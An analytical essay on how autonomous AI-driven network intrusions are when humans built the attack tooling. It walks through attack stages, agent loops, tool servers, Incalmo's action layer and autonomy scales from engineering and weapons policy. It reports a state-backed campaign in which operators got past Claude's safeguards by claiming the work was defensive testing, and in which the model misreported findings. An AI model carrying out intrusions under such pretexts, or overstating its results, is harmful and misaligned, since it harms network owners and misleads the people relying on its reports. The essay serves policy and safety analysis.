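# Human-Built Attack Tooling and the Autonomy of AI Intrusions

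## Network intrusions, AI agents and the software people write for them

Language models can break into computer networks, often using software that people wrote for the purpose. Some of these programs give the model attack tools. Others record which machines it has reached, or turn a general instruction such as "move to that host" into working commands. Security researchers write such software to test networks, and criminals and state hacking groups write it to steal from them.

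People disagree about how much of the resulting break-in to attribute to the model. Suppose that a group of experts spends months building this kind of software, connects a model to it, and types one instruction naming a network and a goal. An hour later, with no further human input, the model has passed through a dozen machines and copied a database. One observer will say that the model acted on its own, since no person chose any of its steps. Another will say that the break-in relied on the experts' knowledge and that the model only chose among options they had built. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) came close to this case with *Incalmo*, for which they wrote about 8,000 lines of Python that let a language model attack a network once a user has supplied a goal and a range of addresses. The successful attacks on their test networks took between 12 and 54 minutes.

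### The stages of an intrusion

The machine an attacker can reach from the internet often does not hold what the attacker wants. In a multi-host intrusion, the attacker breaks into several machines, or hosts, using each to reach the next, until they get to their goal. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour under fifteen aims. Five of these aims are enough to follow an intrusion from beginning to end.

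The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting company, shows how these stages fit together. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a reconstruction by the audit office of the US Congress, dates the start to 10 March, two days after a public warning about a flaw in a widely used web framework. Unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. This was reconnaissance, the gathering of information for later use. They then exploited the flaw to run commands on the portal's server, which MITRE calls "initial access", but they took no data. The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident. Attackers working from the portal searched the databases behind it and found unencrypted user names and passwords, which let them go beyond the portal's own three databases to 48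 unrelated ones. This was lateral movement, the passage from one part of a network to another. Using the passwords was arguably also privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains higher-level permissions. The last stage was exfiltration, the removal of data. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal information, and sent the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections that looked like normal traffic. They continued for about 76 days before Equifax noticed, and they reached the records of at least 145.5 million people.

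In practice the stages repeat, because an attacker who reaches a new machine has to start looking around again. In 2020 a US grand jury indicted four members of the Chinese military over the Equifax breach. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the indictment alleges that they spent several weeks running queries to learn how Equifax had organised its databases, and routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. Much of the work in such an operation is reading what the last command returned and deciding what to try next.

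The people who first entered the portal may not have written the program that got them in. GAO reports that they used software from an unknown source, designed to exploit that particular flaw, and that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough for a successful attack. Intruders relied on other people's software well before language models could take part. Now a model can do the reading and deciding, which researchers have tested on networks that include a laboratory version of Equifax's.

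### How a language model acts

A language model only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a program around it, commonly called an agent or a harness, that turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI agents in general use the same loop.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a certain tool with certain inputs. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message, and control then returns to the user.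 Bolin notes that one request from a user could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In an intrusion, the model's first tool call might run a network scan. The scan returns a list of machines as text, and the model's next output can name one as the target. If the attack fails, the model gets the error message as text too and can try something else. The run can continue without anyone reading the list or the error.

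Even a bare loop contains some human choices. The developers of Codex wrote its default instructions, the descriptions of its built-in tools, and a message that specifies which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user for permission to run a command. They also had to account for the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in and produce at one time. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The same limit is a serious constraint in a long intrusion, where a single command may return pages of file names. This is one reason people write software that keeps an intrusion's records outside the prompt.

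### The kinds of tooling

Tooling here means all the software written before a run that the model uses to act. It excludes code the model writes during the intrusion. Many runs contain both, and a description of the attack software may not make clear which parts a person wrote.

The least specialised tooling consists of general-purpose tools, meaning a command line and standard security programs, with no software written to guide a model through an attack. An example is a Linux machine with a network scanner installed, on which a model can type commands. People wrote the scanner for anyone who wants to know what is on a network. The user, whether a person or a model, decides when to scan, what to scan and what to do with the results.

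A tool server is a program that offers a model a set of tools through a standard connection, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines MCP as an open standard for communication between language models and external systems, and compares it to USB-C. Each MCP tool has a name, a description of what it does and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The server's author decides which tools to list. The harness retrieves this list from the server, and the model can then call any tool on it.

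That decision may be large or very small. Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, has a small package called *mcp-kali-server* that lets a model run terminal commands. Although it is a tool server, it gives the model much the same freedom as a command line. Another server might offer only a handful of narrow functions and so rule out most of what a model could otherwise try. The presence of MCP is also weak evidence that someone built a system for attack, since most of its use is in ordinary business software. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

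An attack framework is software that directs one or more models during an intrusion by assigning tasks, keeping records and passing results between them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example, which was used in a real espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had built the framework around Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The framework divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning for flaws or testing a password, gave the jobs to separate instances of the Claude model, and tracked progress across sessions that lasted for days. It reached its tools through several MCP servers, and most of the tools were open-source security programs.

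An action layer lets a model name a high-level step, such as "scan this network", and then carries out the commands itself. Incalmo's action layer has five such steps: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges, look for information on a host, and take data out. When the model selects the step for moving to another host, code that Singer and colleagues wrote looks up the target's known weaknesses, searches a library for a matching attack and runs it. In a post about the research, Anthropic, whose staff took part in it, likened Incalmo to a translator between the model's intended actions and the commands a computer needs. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Incalmo also supplies the attacks.

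In Incalmo, the language model is the planner, the part of the system that chooses the next step but does not carry it out. Caldera, an older open-source system from MITRE, can plan without a language model by using preset strategies to select from a library of more than 1,000 actions. It can attack several hosts without a person directing each step, and its programmers wrote every rule it uses to choose actions.

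Real systems often combine these kinds of tooling. Incalmo keeps a database of the machines it has found and works out possible routes between them, as an attack framework does, and the espionage group's framework depended on tool servers. Knowing which choices a tool's developers made and which they left open is therefore more useful than knowing the tool's label.

### Build time, launch and run time

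People can contribute to an AI-run intrusion at build time, when they write the tooling; at launch, when someone sets a target and starts the system; and at run time, when the intrusion is under way. Incalmo and the espionage group's framework both involved a good deal of human work, but it was distributed differently across these stages.

| | What people may do | Incalmo | The espionage framework |
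|---|---|---|---|
| Build time | Write tools, instructions and rules for how an attack proceeds | Researchers wrote the five steps, the code that executes them and the record-keeping | The group wrote the framework and the links to existing security programs |
| Launch | Choose a target and a goal, and start the run | A user states the goal and a range of network addresses | An operator entered a target and told Claude that the work was defensive testing |
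| Run time | Approve steps, correct errors, redirect or stop the run | The model plans until it signals that it has finished or time runs out | Operators reviewed findings and approved the move to more serious steps |

A built-in decision is a choice about how an attack proceeds that developers made when they wrote the tooling. For example, when the model planning an attack through Incalmo issues a command to take data out of a network, the software finds the shortest path back to the attacker's machine and sends the data along it. The model doesn't choose between a short path and a stealthy one during the run, because the developers already chose the short one. Built-in decisions can be general, like this one, or they can reflect what the developers knew about a target. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tooling with their test scenarios in mind, and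 that an attack on real networks would need new tools.

During a run, a person may do no more than approve a step. An approval gate is a point where the run stops until a person allows it to continue. The operators of the espionage campaign had to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation and the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and they made the final decision about which data to take. Ordinary agents have gates too. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not prescribe how, so whether a gate exists depends on whoever builds the software around the model.

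Correcting errors takes more effort than approving steps. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, and Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check its results carefully. With PentestGPT, an earlier system for security testing, a human operator enters every command the system recommends, and Singer and colleagues typed each one by hand when they tested it. An experienced operator could catch a bad command before running it, but someone who launches Incalmo and walks away depends on what its developers foresaw and on how well the model plans.

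Some proposed rules for AI turn on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack "autonomously", so how they apply may depend heavily on which of these human contributions count. Current usage does not settle that question. Singer and colleagues call Incalmo autonomous although people wrote the code behind every step it can take, and Anthropic described the espionage campaign as largely autonomous although people decided at certain points whether it could proceed.

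## What "autonomous" can mean when the human work was done beforehand

People call a system autonomous when it runs without anyone intervening, when it makes its own choices, or when it has the skill to do a job unaided. A human intruder working alone usually meets all three criteria. An AI can run an intrusion without anyone intervening and still not fully meet the other two, because people may have made some of the choices and supplied much of the skill when they built its tools.

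### Independence, discretion and self-sufficiency

A run is fully independent if nobody approves a step, corrects an error, supplies missing information or changes the goal between launch and the end of the run. Logs usually show whether anyone intervened, but they are less useful for finding out whether the system needed the help. An operator may step in out of caution when the run would have succeeded anyway, or may watch, ready to stop the run, and never do so. Anyone who claims a run was independent should therefore specify whether people did not intervene, did not need to, or could not.

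Discretion is the number and importance of the choices that people left open at launch and the system then made. A choice is open if nobody's code or instructions fixed what to do in the situation that arose. It is important if another option would have changed which machines the intruder reached, how much harm followed or whether the attack worked. This definition concerns what people decided, not physical causes. A language model's output follows from its weights, its input and usually some random sampling, so in one sense a computation settles everything it does. But nobody at the company that trained the model decided that it would try the backup server before the mail server, whereas somebody probably did decide that order for a script that does the same thing.

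Self-sufficiency is the extent to which the system itself supplies the competence that a run draws on. One test is to remove a component, or replace it with something generic, and see whether the run still succeeds. The answer depends on what counts as the system. Incalmo and its model together are self-sufficient on the networks that Singer and colleagues built, but the action layer supplies the attack code there, not the model. It is more useful to ask which part supplies the competence during the run than whether it came from people originally, since a language model also learned most of what it knows from human writing.

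### Four cases that separate the senses

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the early internet and slowed or stopped thousands of machines. Page's *(long) report on the Internet Worm*, written that month, classified it as a worm, a program that runs by itself and passes working copies of itself to other machines. It was about as independent as software can be, and even Morris could not stop it. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late.

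The worm had almost no discretion. It entered machines by a few methods that Morris had written into it, and it guessed passwords using a word list it carried. If a copy found another copy already on a machine, it usually gave up, but Morris had programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven so that administrators could not keep it out with a fake copy. He badly underestimated how often copies would meet, and the duplicates overwhelmed the machines. A person who wanted to stay hidden would have noticed and slowed down, but the worm could only keep following its instructions. It was self-sufficient within a narrow range because it carried everything it needed to enter certain kinds of Unix machine, but once administrators had closed the flaws, it had nothing else to try.

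A script that calls a language model once is a less clear case. Such a script might scan a network, try some stolen passwords and copy whatever it can open, stopping once to send a list to a model and act on the reply. The model's decision is minor if it picks which ten files to copy first, but if it picks which company to attack, it makes the choice that most people would care about. Both runs are fully independent and each contains one model call, so counting calls is a poor way to measure discretion. In both runs the model contributes little of the competence, because the rest of the break-in would still work if the script picked from the list at random.

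A model that plans an entire intrusion from a command line but must wait for a person's approval before entering each new machine lacks independence, because it can't continue if nobody is there to approve. It still has a great deal of discretion, because it decides what to look for, which route to take and which machine to propose, while the person can only accept or refuse. Refusing takes back some of that discretion. An approver who understands the proposal and could suggest a better one may take back a lot, while one who clicks "yes" within two seconds takes back very little. The approval gate doesn't change the model's self-sufficiency, because permission to proceed doesn't make the model more skilled.

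Many chess engines begin a game from an opening book, a stored list of good early moves that people compiled from past games. The engine looks up its replies until the opponent plays something unlisted, and then it has to search ahead and evaluate positions itself. Nobody helps it during the game, so it is fully independent throughout, but its discretion goes from almost none to nearly total when it leaves the book. Although the programmers wrote the search procedure, they could not predict the move it will produce in an unfamiliar position, and they may be much weaker players than the engine. Taking the book away is a fair test of self-sufficiency, and a strong engine passes it. A beginner with the same book would play like a master for ten moves and then play badly.

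The rules of chess limit an engine to legal moves but let it choose among them, while an opening book chooses the move for it. Attack tooling contains built-in decisions of both kinds. Incalmo's five steps work like a list of legal moves, but its rule for sending data out by the shortest path is closer to a book move.

### How engineers have graded automation

Engineers faced these problems long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It is best known for its ten-level scale of automation. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer for execution. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, recommends one or selects one, and the person can ignore it. At level 5, an approval gate, the computer carries out its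 selection if the person approves. At level 6, it leaves the person enough time to stop it. From level 7 up, it does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

This scale covers only the operator and the computer, so anything a programmer built into the computer beforehand counts as the computer's part. The Morris worm would therefore rank near the top, level with a system that worked out every step for itself.

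In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a refinement, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each stage gets its own level, so a system might gather data automatically and leave the decision to a person. This suits intrusions well because tooling is often strong at some stages and absent at others. For instance, an action layer handles most of the execution, while the model handles most of the deciding. But both count as automation, so human work done at build time does not lower the score here either. A high level at the deciding stage could describe a language model choosing an action or a rule that somebody wrote years earlier.

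NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) rates autonomy on three axes, which are human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The NIST-sponsored working group that produced it, with members from the armed forces, government laboratories and contractors, included the last two because human independence alone would make a washing machine highly autonomous, since it needs no help during a wash cycle. The worm would score very high on human independence and poorly on mission complexity.

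One measure the group proposed for the environment is the ratio of all the moves open to a robot to those that would serve its mission. In the middle of a flat, empty field every direction is fine and the ratio is one. It rises as good moves become rarer. NIST wrote the framework for powered physical machines, so applying it to software is a stretch, but the idea still applies. A model at a command line can type an enormous number of commands, few of which will help. A model using Incalmo chooses among five steps and their targets, which rules out most of the unhelpful commands. The tooling makes the environment simpler for the planner, though the network is the same.

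This framework counts build-time work, at least in part. Its measures of human independence include the share of mission time during which operators interact with the machine and the percentage of the mission plan that people generated beforehand. A vehicle that follows a human-drawn route unattended would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. But a mission plan concerns a particular mission, and the framework treats general abilities such as sensing, planning and acting as the machine's own. On the most natural reading, a script listing which machines to attack and in what order would lower the score, while a general routine for moving between hosts would not. That distinction is sensible, but Incalmo's tooling would fall on both sides of it, because its routines are general but were written with particular test networks in mind. The working group did not set weights for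 the measures, and it thought a single combined index would probably oversimplify.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues for dropping levels of autonomy altogether. It cites in support a 2012 Defense Science Board task force that advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over defining them. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and machines may share each one differently. The levels also cannot be reliably ranked, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on what the article calls self-directedness, or freedom from outside control.

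Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate the opposite combination with NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more alone than the engineers who micromanaged them allowed, because a mistake would have been so serious. They call this under-reliance, and they call it over-trust when people give a machine more freedom than it can handle. Their notion of self-directedness covers both independence and discretion. That is good enough for a rover but too coarse for attack tooling, where a run may have no outside control and still follow choices someone else made beforehand.

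They also consider the phrase "autonomous system" a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation. Even a thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed if the job is small enough. Software may work very well alone inside what they call its competence envelope, which reflects its designer's intent, and fail outside it. Build-time work sets the size of that envelope but does not make the machine less autonomous inside it. An intrusion system that needs no help on ten networks its designers had in mind may need a lot on an eleventh, so calling it autonomous is incomplete without specifying the networks and tasks.

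### Scales for AI agents

Recent writers have adapted these ideas to language models, and they disagree more openly about build-time work. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) borrows a distinction from robotics: an automated system, such as a welding robot, carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, while an autonomous system must adapt to situations its designers never programmed it for. Mayoral-Vilches, who develops an open-source security agent, complains that companies sell automated tools as autonomous ones, which may lead customers to reduce oversight when they need it most.

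Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of such flaws. Its makers advertised that it needed no human input, but their security team reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before submitting them. He takes this as evidence that humans were in the loop. It is fairly weak evidence about the search itself, because the review came after XBOW had found the flaws, and the company said its purpose was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. More relevant to tooling is his point that people wrote XBOW's prompts, built and connected its attack tools and guided the logic of its decisions. He concludes from this that the AI was an assistant and not an autonomous hacker.

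So he counts build-time work in his argument but not in his scale. The scale runs from Level 0, a person with no tools, to Level 5, full autonomy, which he regarded in June 2025 as an aspiration that no system had met. A table assigns levels according to which of four tasks a system performs (planning, scanning, exploiting flaws and mitigating them), regardless of who wrote the tools. PentestGPT, which plans while a person executes, is at Level 2. A system that requires human clicks can reach Level 3 at most, and a system cannot reach Level 5 if a person could veto even one of its actions. The scale also fits attackers poorly. Intruders have no reason to fix the flaws they exploit, so by the table even an unattended attack system would stay at Level 3.

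*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) draws a similar line, defining automation as the execution of predefined rules under a significant degree of human control and autonomy as independent decision-making in unpredictable environments. The Morris worm fits neither definition, because it followed predefined rules under nobody's control. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) likens the bottom level of its scale, no autonomy, to hard-coding a task. The worm belongs at that level, although it ranks near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because work done at build time counts fully against a system's autonomy. At the higher levels, however, the scale measures independence instead of discretion, since the rating depends on whether a human might have to take over.

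*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each defined by the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at Level 1, shares it as a collaborator at Level 2, and gives advice and preferences as a consultant at Level 3. At Level 4, the user is an approver who signs off on consequential actions and helps only when the agent gets stuck. At Level 5, the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence.

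"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates all five of its levels with one agent whose model, tools and environment stay the same. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Tooling that confines a model to a few actions would likewise lower its agency without changing its autonomy. The people who wrote the tooling are not users, so their work does not count as user involvement.

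The effect is clearest in the test that Feng and colleagues propose. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs. Suppose a model fails at a multi-host intrusion alone but succeeds with a person's advice. If someone then writes that person's expertise into an action layer and the model succeeds without help, its measured autonomy rises from Level 3 to Level 5 because people did more of the work in advance. This is consistent with what they set out to measure. They would record the tools separately, in certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools. A developer who changed the tools would have to renew the certificate. Anyone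 who quotes only the level leaves out this specification.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to characterise agents that organisations create for themselves, and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That finding makes more sense if full autonomy requires broad discretion and the competence to use it, as well as independence. If independence alone were enough, the finding would be hard to defend, since the Morris worm ran without anyone's help in 1988.

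Two runs show how much the schemes differ. In one, Incalmo attacks a network unattended. In the other, a model with general-purpose tools plans freely but waits for approval at set points. The placements below apply each scheme's criteria to both runs.

| Scheme | Incalmo, unattended | Free planning with approval gates |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 or higher | Level 5 at each gate |
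| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | High at all four stages | High, except at the deciding stage |
| NIST, human independence only | High on interaction time; on planning, depends on how much of the tooling counts as a plan | Lower on interaction time, high on planning |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3, since it repairs nothing | Level 3 at most |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 | Level 4 |

Most of the schemes rate the Incalmo run as more autonomous than the gated one, although the gated model makes more of the choices and supplies more of the skill. The difference may matter little for safety. Feng and colleagues point out that if a Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to succeed, its risks are similar to those of a Level 5 agent that succeeds alone.

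### The autonomous weapons precedent

Soldiers, lawyers and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which receive most of their human input in advance. Engineers specify what a target looks like and commanders decide where and when to send the weapon, but nobody confirms each strike.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A missile that flies by itself to a target selected by an operator is only semi-autonomous. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. Mayoral-Vilches, however, would not call a system fully autonomous if an operator could override it.

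The American definition requires a weapon to act independently and select its own targets. Work done while building the weapon doesn't affect the classification, even if engineers spent years on the software that recognises a tank. But the directive does make people responsible for that work. Developers have to test the weapon rigorously, senior officials have to review most autonomous designs, and the design has to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

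Build-time work has a larger role in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, a 2015 joint report by the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs and Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law. The report defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after people have decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. No human is in the loop in the ordinary sense, but people remain "in the wider loop" if they program the characteristics of the targets, choose the weapon for the mission, assess the likely harm to civilians and decide to launch. The report holds that this can amount to meaningful human control over the operation as a whole, but does not conclude that the weapon is any less autonomous during the attack.

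That is a useful way to describe an intrusion with elaborate tooling, since it acknowledges the prior work without denying that the model ran alone. But the comparison fails in several places. Choosing a target is a less distinct event in a multi-host intrusion than it is for a missile. If the target is the company's network, the user who launches Incalmo has selected it and the system looks semi-autonomous. If each machine is a target, the model selects a dozen of them and the system looks autonomous. The directive doesn't resolve this, because it expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities.

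The wider loop also assumes some connection between the people in it. In an army, those who specify the targets and those who order the launch belong to one chain of command and know what the weapon is for. The developers of an open-source network scanner supply a capability but don't direct the attack, and they have no such connection to the spies who later attach the scanner to a model. An attack framework that a group writes for its own campaign is much closer to the Dutch case, but even then the criteria may not be predefined the way a tank's outline is, because a language model can write new code during the run and pursue an opening that no designer considered.

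The greatest difference is in the purpose of human control. In the weapons debate, it is meant to protect civilians and ensure that someone answers for unlawful killing, so finding a responsible commander in the wider loop is reassuring. A criminal who designs attack tooling and chooses the victims is also in the wider loop, and may have excellent control. Establishing this would help a court decide whom to punish, but it would not make the victims safer. If the criminal passed the tooling on, the next person to launch it might need very little of the skill that went into building it.

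## Which decisions the tooling makes in advance

How much skill a new user needs depends on how much the tool's developers have already decided. Attack tooling ranges from programs that find machines on a network, whose developers have decided very little about an intrusion, to programs that enter a named company's network and copy a named database, whose developers have decided nearly everything. Most tools fall between these extremes.

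### Five questions to ask of any tooling

Five questions will uncover most of the built-in decisions in a piece of tooling, the choices that its authors fixed at build time.

- Does the tooling fix which actions are possible? If its authors provided no means of deleting files, the model cannot plan to delete any.
- Does it fix how to carry out each action? An intruder can enter a machine with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and the authors may have chosen one.
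- Does it fix the order? Authors may require a scan before any break-in, or let the model start wherever it likes.
- Does it fix when to stop? Authors may set a time limit or write a test for success, or they may leave the model to announce that it has finished.
- Does it fix the target? This may be a company, a range of addresses or a single machine, and authors can settle one of these while leaving the others open.

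Whether the tooling has made a decision in advance is often a matter of degree. Some built-in decisions are defaults that a model can override if it knows how, while others leave it no alternative. A tool's author can also influence a choice without fixing it, for instance by writing in the tool's description that it works best after a scan. Whoever launches a run may settle a decision that the author left open, so two runs with the same tooling can leave the model different amounts of discretion.

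### From a network scanner to an action layer

A network scanner sends messages to a range of addresses, reports which machines answer and what software they run, and stops at the end of the range. Its developers limited it to gathering information and wrote the routines for sending messages and interpreting replies. The user chooses the target and decides what to do before and after the scan.

Even within a scan, many of the settings chosen by a tool's developers are only defaults, which an agent can change. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave several coding agents a standard set of security programs and 120 practice targets, each running a vulnerable application. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Claude Code scanned every port (the numbered channels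 through which a machine offers its services) in one session, only the 1,000 most common ports in another, and its own list of ports in a third. Wang and colleagues regard this inconsistency as a weakness, so they built a system called CheckMate, for which they wrote the scan's settings in advance and left only details such as the address to fill in. CheckMate's developers therefore made a choice that Claude Code had made for itself, even though both systems could run the same scanner.

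A curated tool server lets its developers control which actions are possible. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict example, STRIATUM-CTF, built for capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. A check based on the Model Context Protocol restricts every action the model proposes to commands the system can run. STRIATUM-CTF solved 13 of 15 practice problems and then came first among 22 teams in a university contest. Its results did not differ significantly between runs with 4,147 lines of background material and runs with 55. He and colleagues take this to suggest that the restrictions mattered more than the background material, but the test varied only the background material, so it cannot measure what the restrictions contributed.

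A server like this determines which actions are possible and what form their inputs take. If each tool is a finished routine, and not just a way to start a standard program, the server's developers have also decided how each action is carried out. They have not decided the order of the actions or when to stop. They have not decided the target either, unless they restrict which addresses the tools accept.

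A playbook is a written procedure that a model has to follow during an attack. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) tested one in the form of a tree of tasks based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour. People decided beforehand which tasks could arise and how one should lead to another, whereas PentestGPT's model draws up its own tree and revises it as results come in. The playbook does not specify the target, and because ATT&CK describes behaviour in general terms, it does not specify the exact commands either.

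With the playbook, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, completed 71.8 per cent of the subtasks on ten practice machines, while GPT-4, a much more capable model, completed 78.6 per cent. The small gap suggests that the tree supplied much of the planning that would otherwise have set the two models apart. But each machine was a separate exercise, and a fixed tree may be less useful on a network whose layout determines what is worth doing next.

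Some frameworks fix the order of an attack's phases but not of every task within them. *VulnBot* (2025) describes one that divides the work into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, with separate instructions for each. Within this sequence, a language model drafts a graph of tasks that shows which ones depend on others. The framework also has a preset way of responding to failure. According to the paper, it classifies each failure as either a tool error or a strategy error and applies a different remedy to each.

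Fixing the phases can matter a great deal in a multi-host intrusion, where each captured machine calls for new reconnaissance. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that VulnBot's rigid procedures adapted poorly to particular situations, and that VulnBot repeated stages it had already completed and sometimes declared success too early. VulnBot had up to 40 rounds per task, but its failed attempts lasted only about 33 on average. Most of these attempts therefore ended before the limit, often because of the model's own misjudgements.

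An action layer roughly reverses a playbook's division of decisions. Its developers choose the possible actions and how to carry them out, and the model decides their order. The user supplies the target, and the model usually has some say in when to stop. A playbook and an action layer of the same length can therefore leave a model with very different work to do, so the amount of tooling is a poor measure of how much its developers decided.

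### Decisions for any network and decisions for one victim

These questions do not separate decisions that would be useful against any network from those made for a particular victim. If the tooling specifies only how to recognise a database, the system must still find out where the victim's databases are, whereas a decision made for that victim provides some of that information.

One way to distinguish decisions built into general tools from those made for a specific attack is to ask whether they required knowledge of the victim. Developers can write a scanner without that knowledge, and Robert Morris could give his worm a list of likely passwords without it. A criminal needs it to write down which server at a certain company holds the customer records. A model given that note doesn't have to search for the server, so its success reveals little about whether it could have found the server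 on its own.

Many decisions fall between these, because developers often prepare for a type of victim. He and colleagues observe that specialised attack systems tend to appear once a kind of attack has become routine enough to write down, and that their stored knowledge works only in the cases it covers. Tooling can also suit the tests its developers use. PentestAgent, which searches online for published exploits, succeeded on 74.2 per cent of a 67-target benchmark made for it but scored 21 per cent on a shared one. The gap makes the higher figure a weak guide to performance elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the developers tailored PentestAgent to their own targets, because the shared tasks may have been harder.

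Incalmo builds in both general and specific decisions. Singer and colleagues used a program to generate 30 of their 40 test networks. It connected groups of machines at random and gave each step of an attack path a software flaw or a misconfiguration, such as a password left in plain text. The tooling contained no route through any of these networks, so the model and the software had to find one during the run. But the researchers knew which kinds of flaw could appear, and as an ethical precaution they limited Incalmo's library of exploits to flaws in their own networks. In an earlier version of their paper, the library had nine exploits, enough for the ten networks they had then.

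Incalmo's design thus suits a fairly wide range of network layouts, but only specific network weaknesses. On a real network, the same five steps would still make sense, but a lateral move would fail wherever it needed an exploit that the library lacked. This is consistent with Anthropic's caution that attackers would need new tools to threaten real networks.

### How Incalmo works

Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code and described its runs in detail, so readers can trace individual decisions to the model or to the software. A run begins with a prompt that introduces Incalmo, the scenario and the goal. In an earlier version, the description of the available functions took up 147 lines. The broad goal was to reach the critical machines and take all the critical data. For the Equifax-like network, the only other information about the target was a range of internet addresses.

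The researchers wrote both the software and the prompts, so they made both the build-time and the launch decisions in their experiments. The choice of target still counts as a launch decision because another user could choose a different network without rewriting the software.

After reading the prompt, the model writes short programs in Python. Each program either requests information or performs actions, using the action layer's five high-level steps, which Singer and colleagues call tasks. The model can combine tasks with ordinary Python code, such as a loop that searches every captured machine in turn. If a program has a mistake, Incalmo returns the error message and the model can try again. The model writes these programs during the run, so they are not part of the tooling, but they can affect the target only through tasks that people provided.

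In the standard version of Incalmo, one language model plans the attack and conventional programs carry out the tasks. Singer and colleagues call these programs task agents, a slightly misleading name because they contain no language model. The researchers also classify Incalmo as a multi-agent system, which could give the impression that a team of models carries out the attack.

The researchers built several decisions into each task agent. The scanning agent runs two standard programs with settings the researchers chose. The agent for finding information looks for data and passwords in common directories, so it could miss a password stored somewhere unusual. The only exploits available to the agents for moving between hosts and gaining privileges are those in the library, even if the model could name another. The built-in method for taking data out uses the shortest path, and a user could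 add a stealthier one only by writing new tooling.

The environment state service, one of three that support the model and the task agents, records the machines, software and passwords that the attack has found so far. Code written by the researchers reads the output of each command, extracts what it recognises and updates the record. This saves space in the model's context window, but it also means that the researchers decided in advance what counts as a finding. An experienced intruder might notice an odd file name or an administrator's comment, but the model may never see such clues if the code does not extract them.

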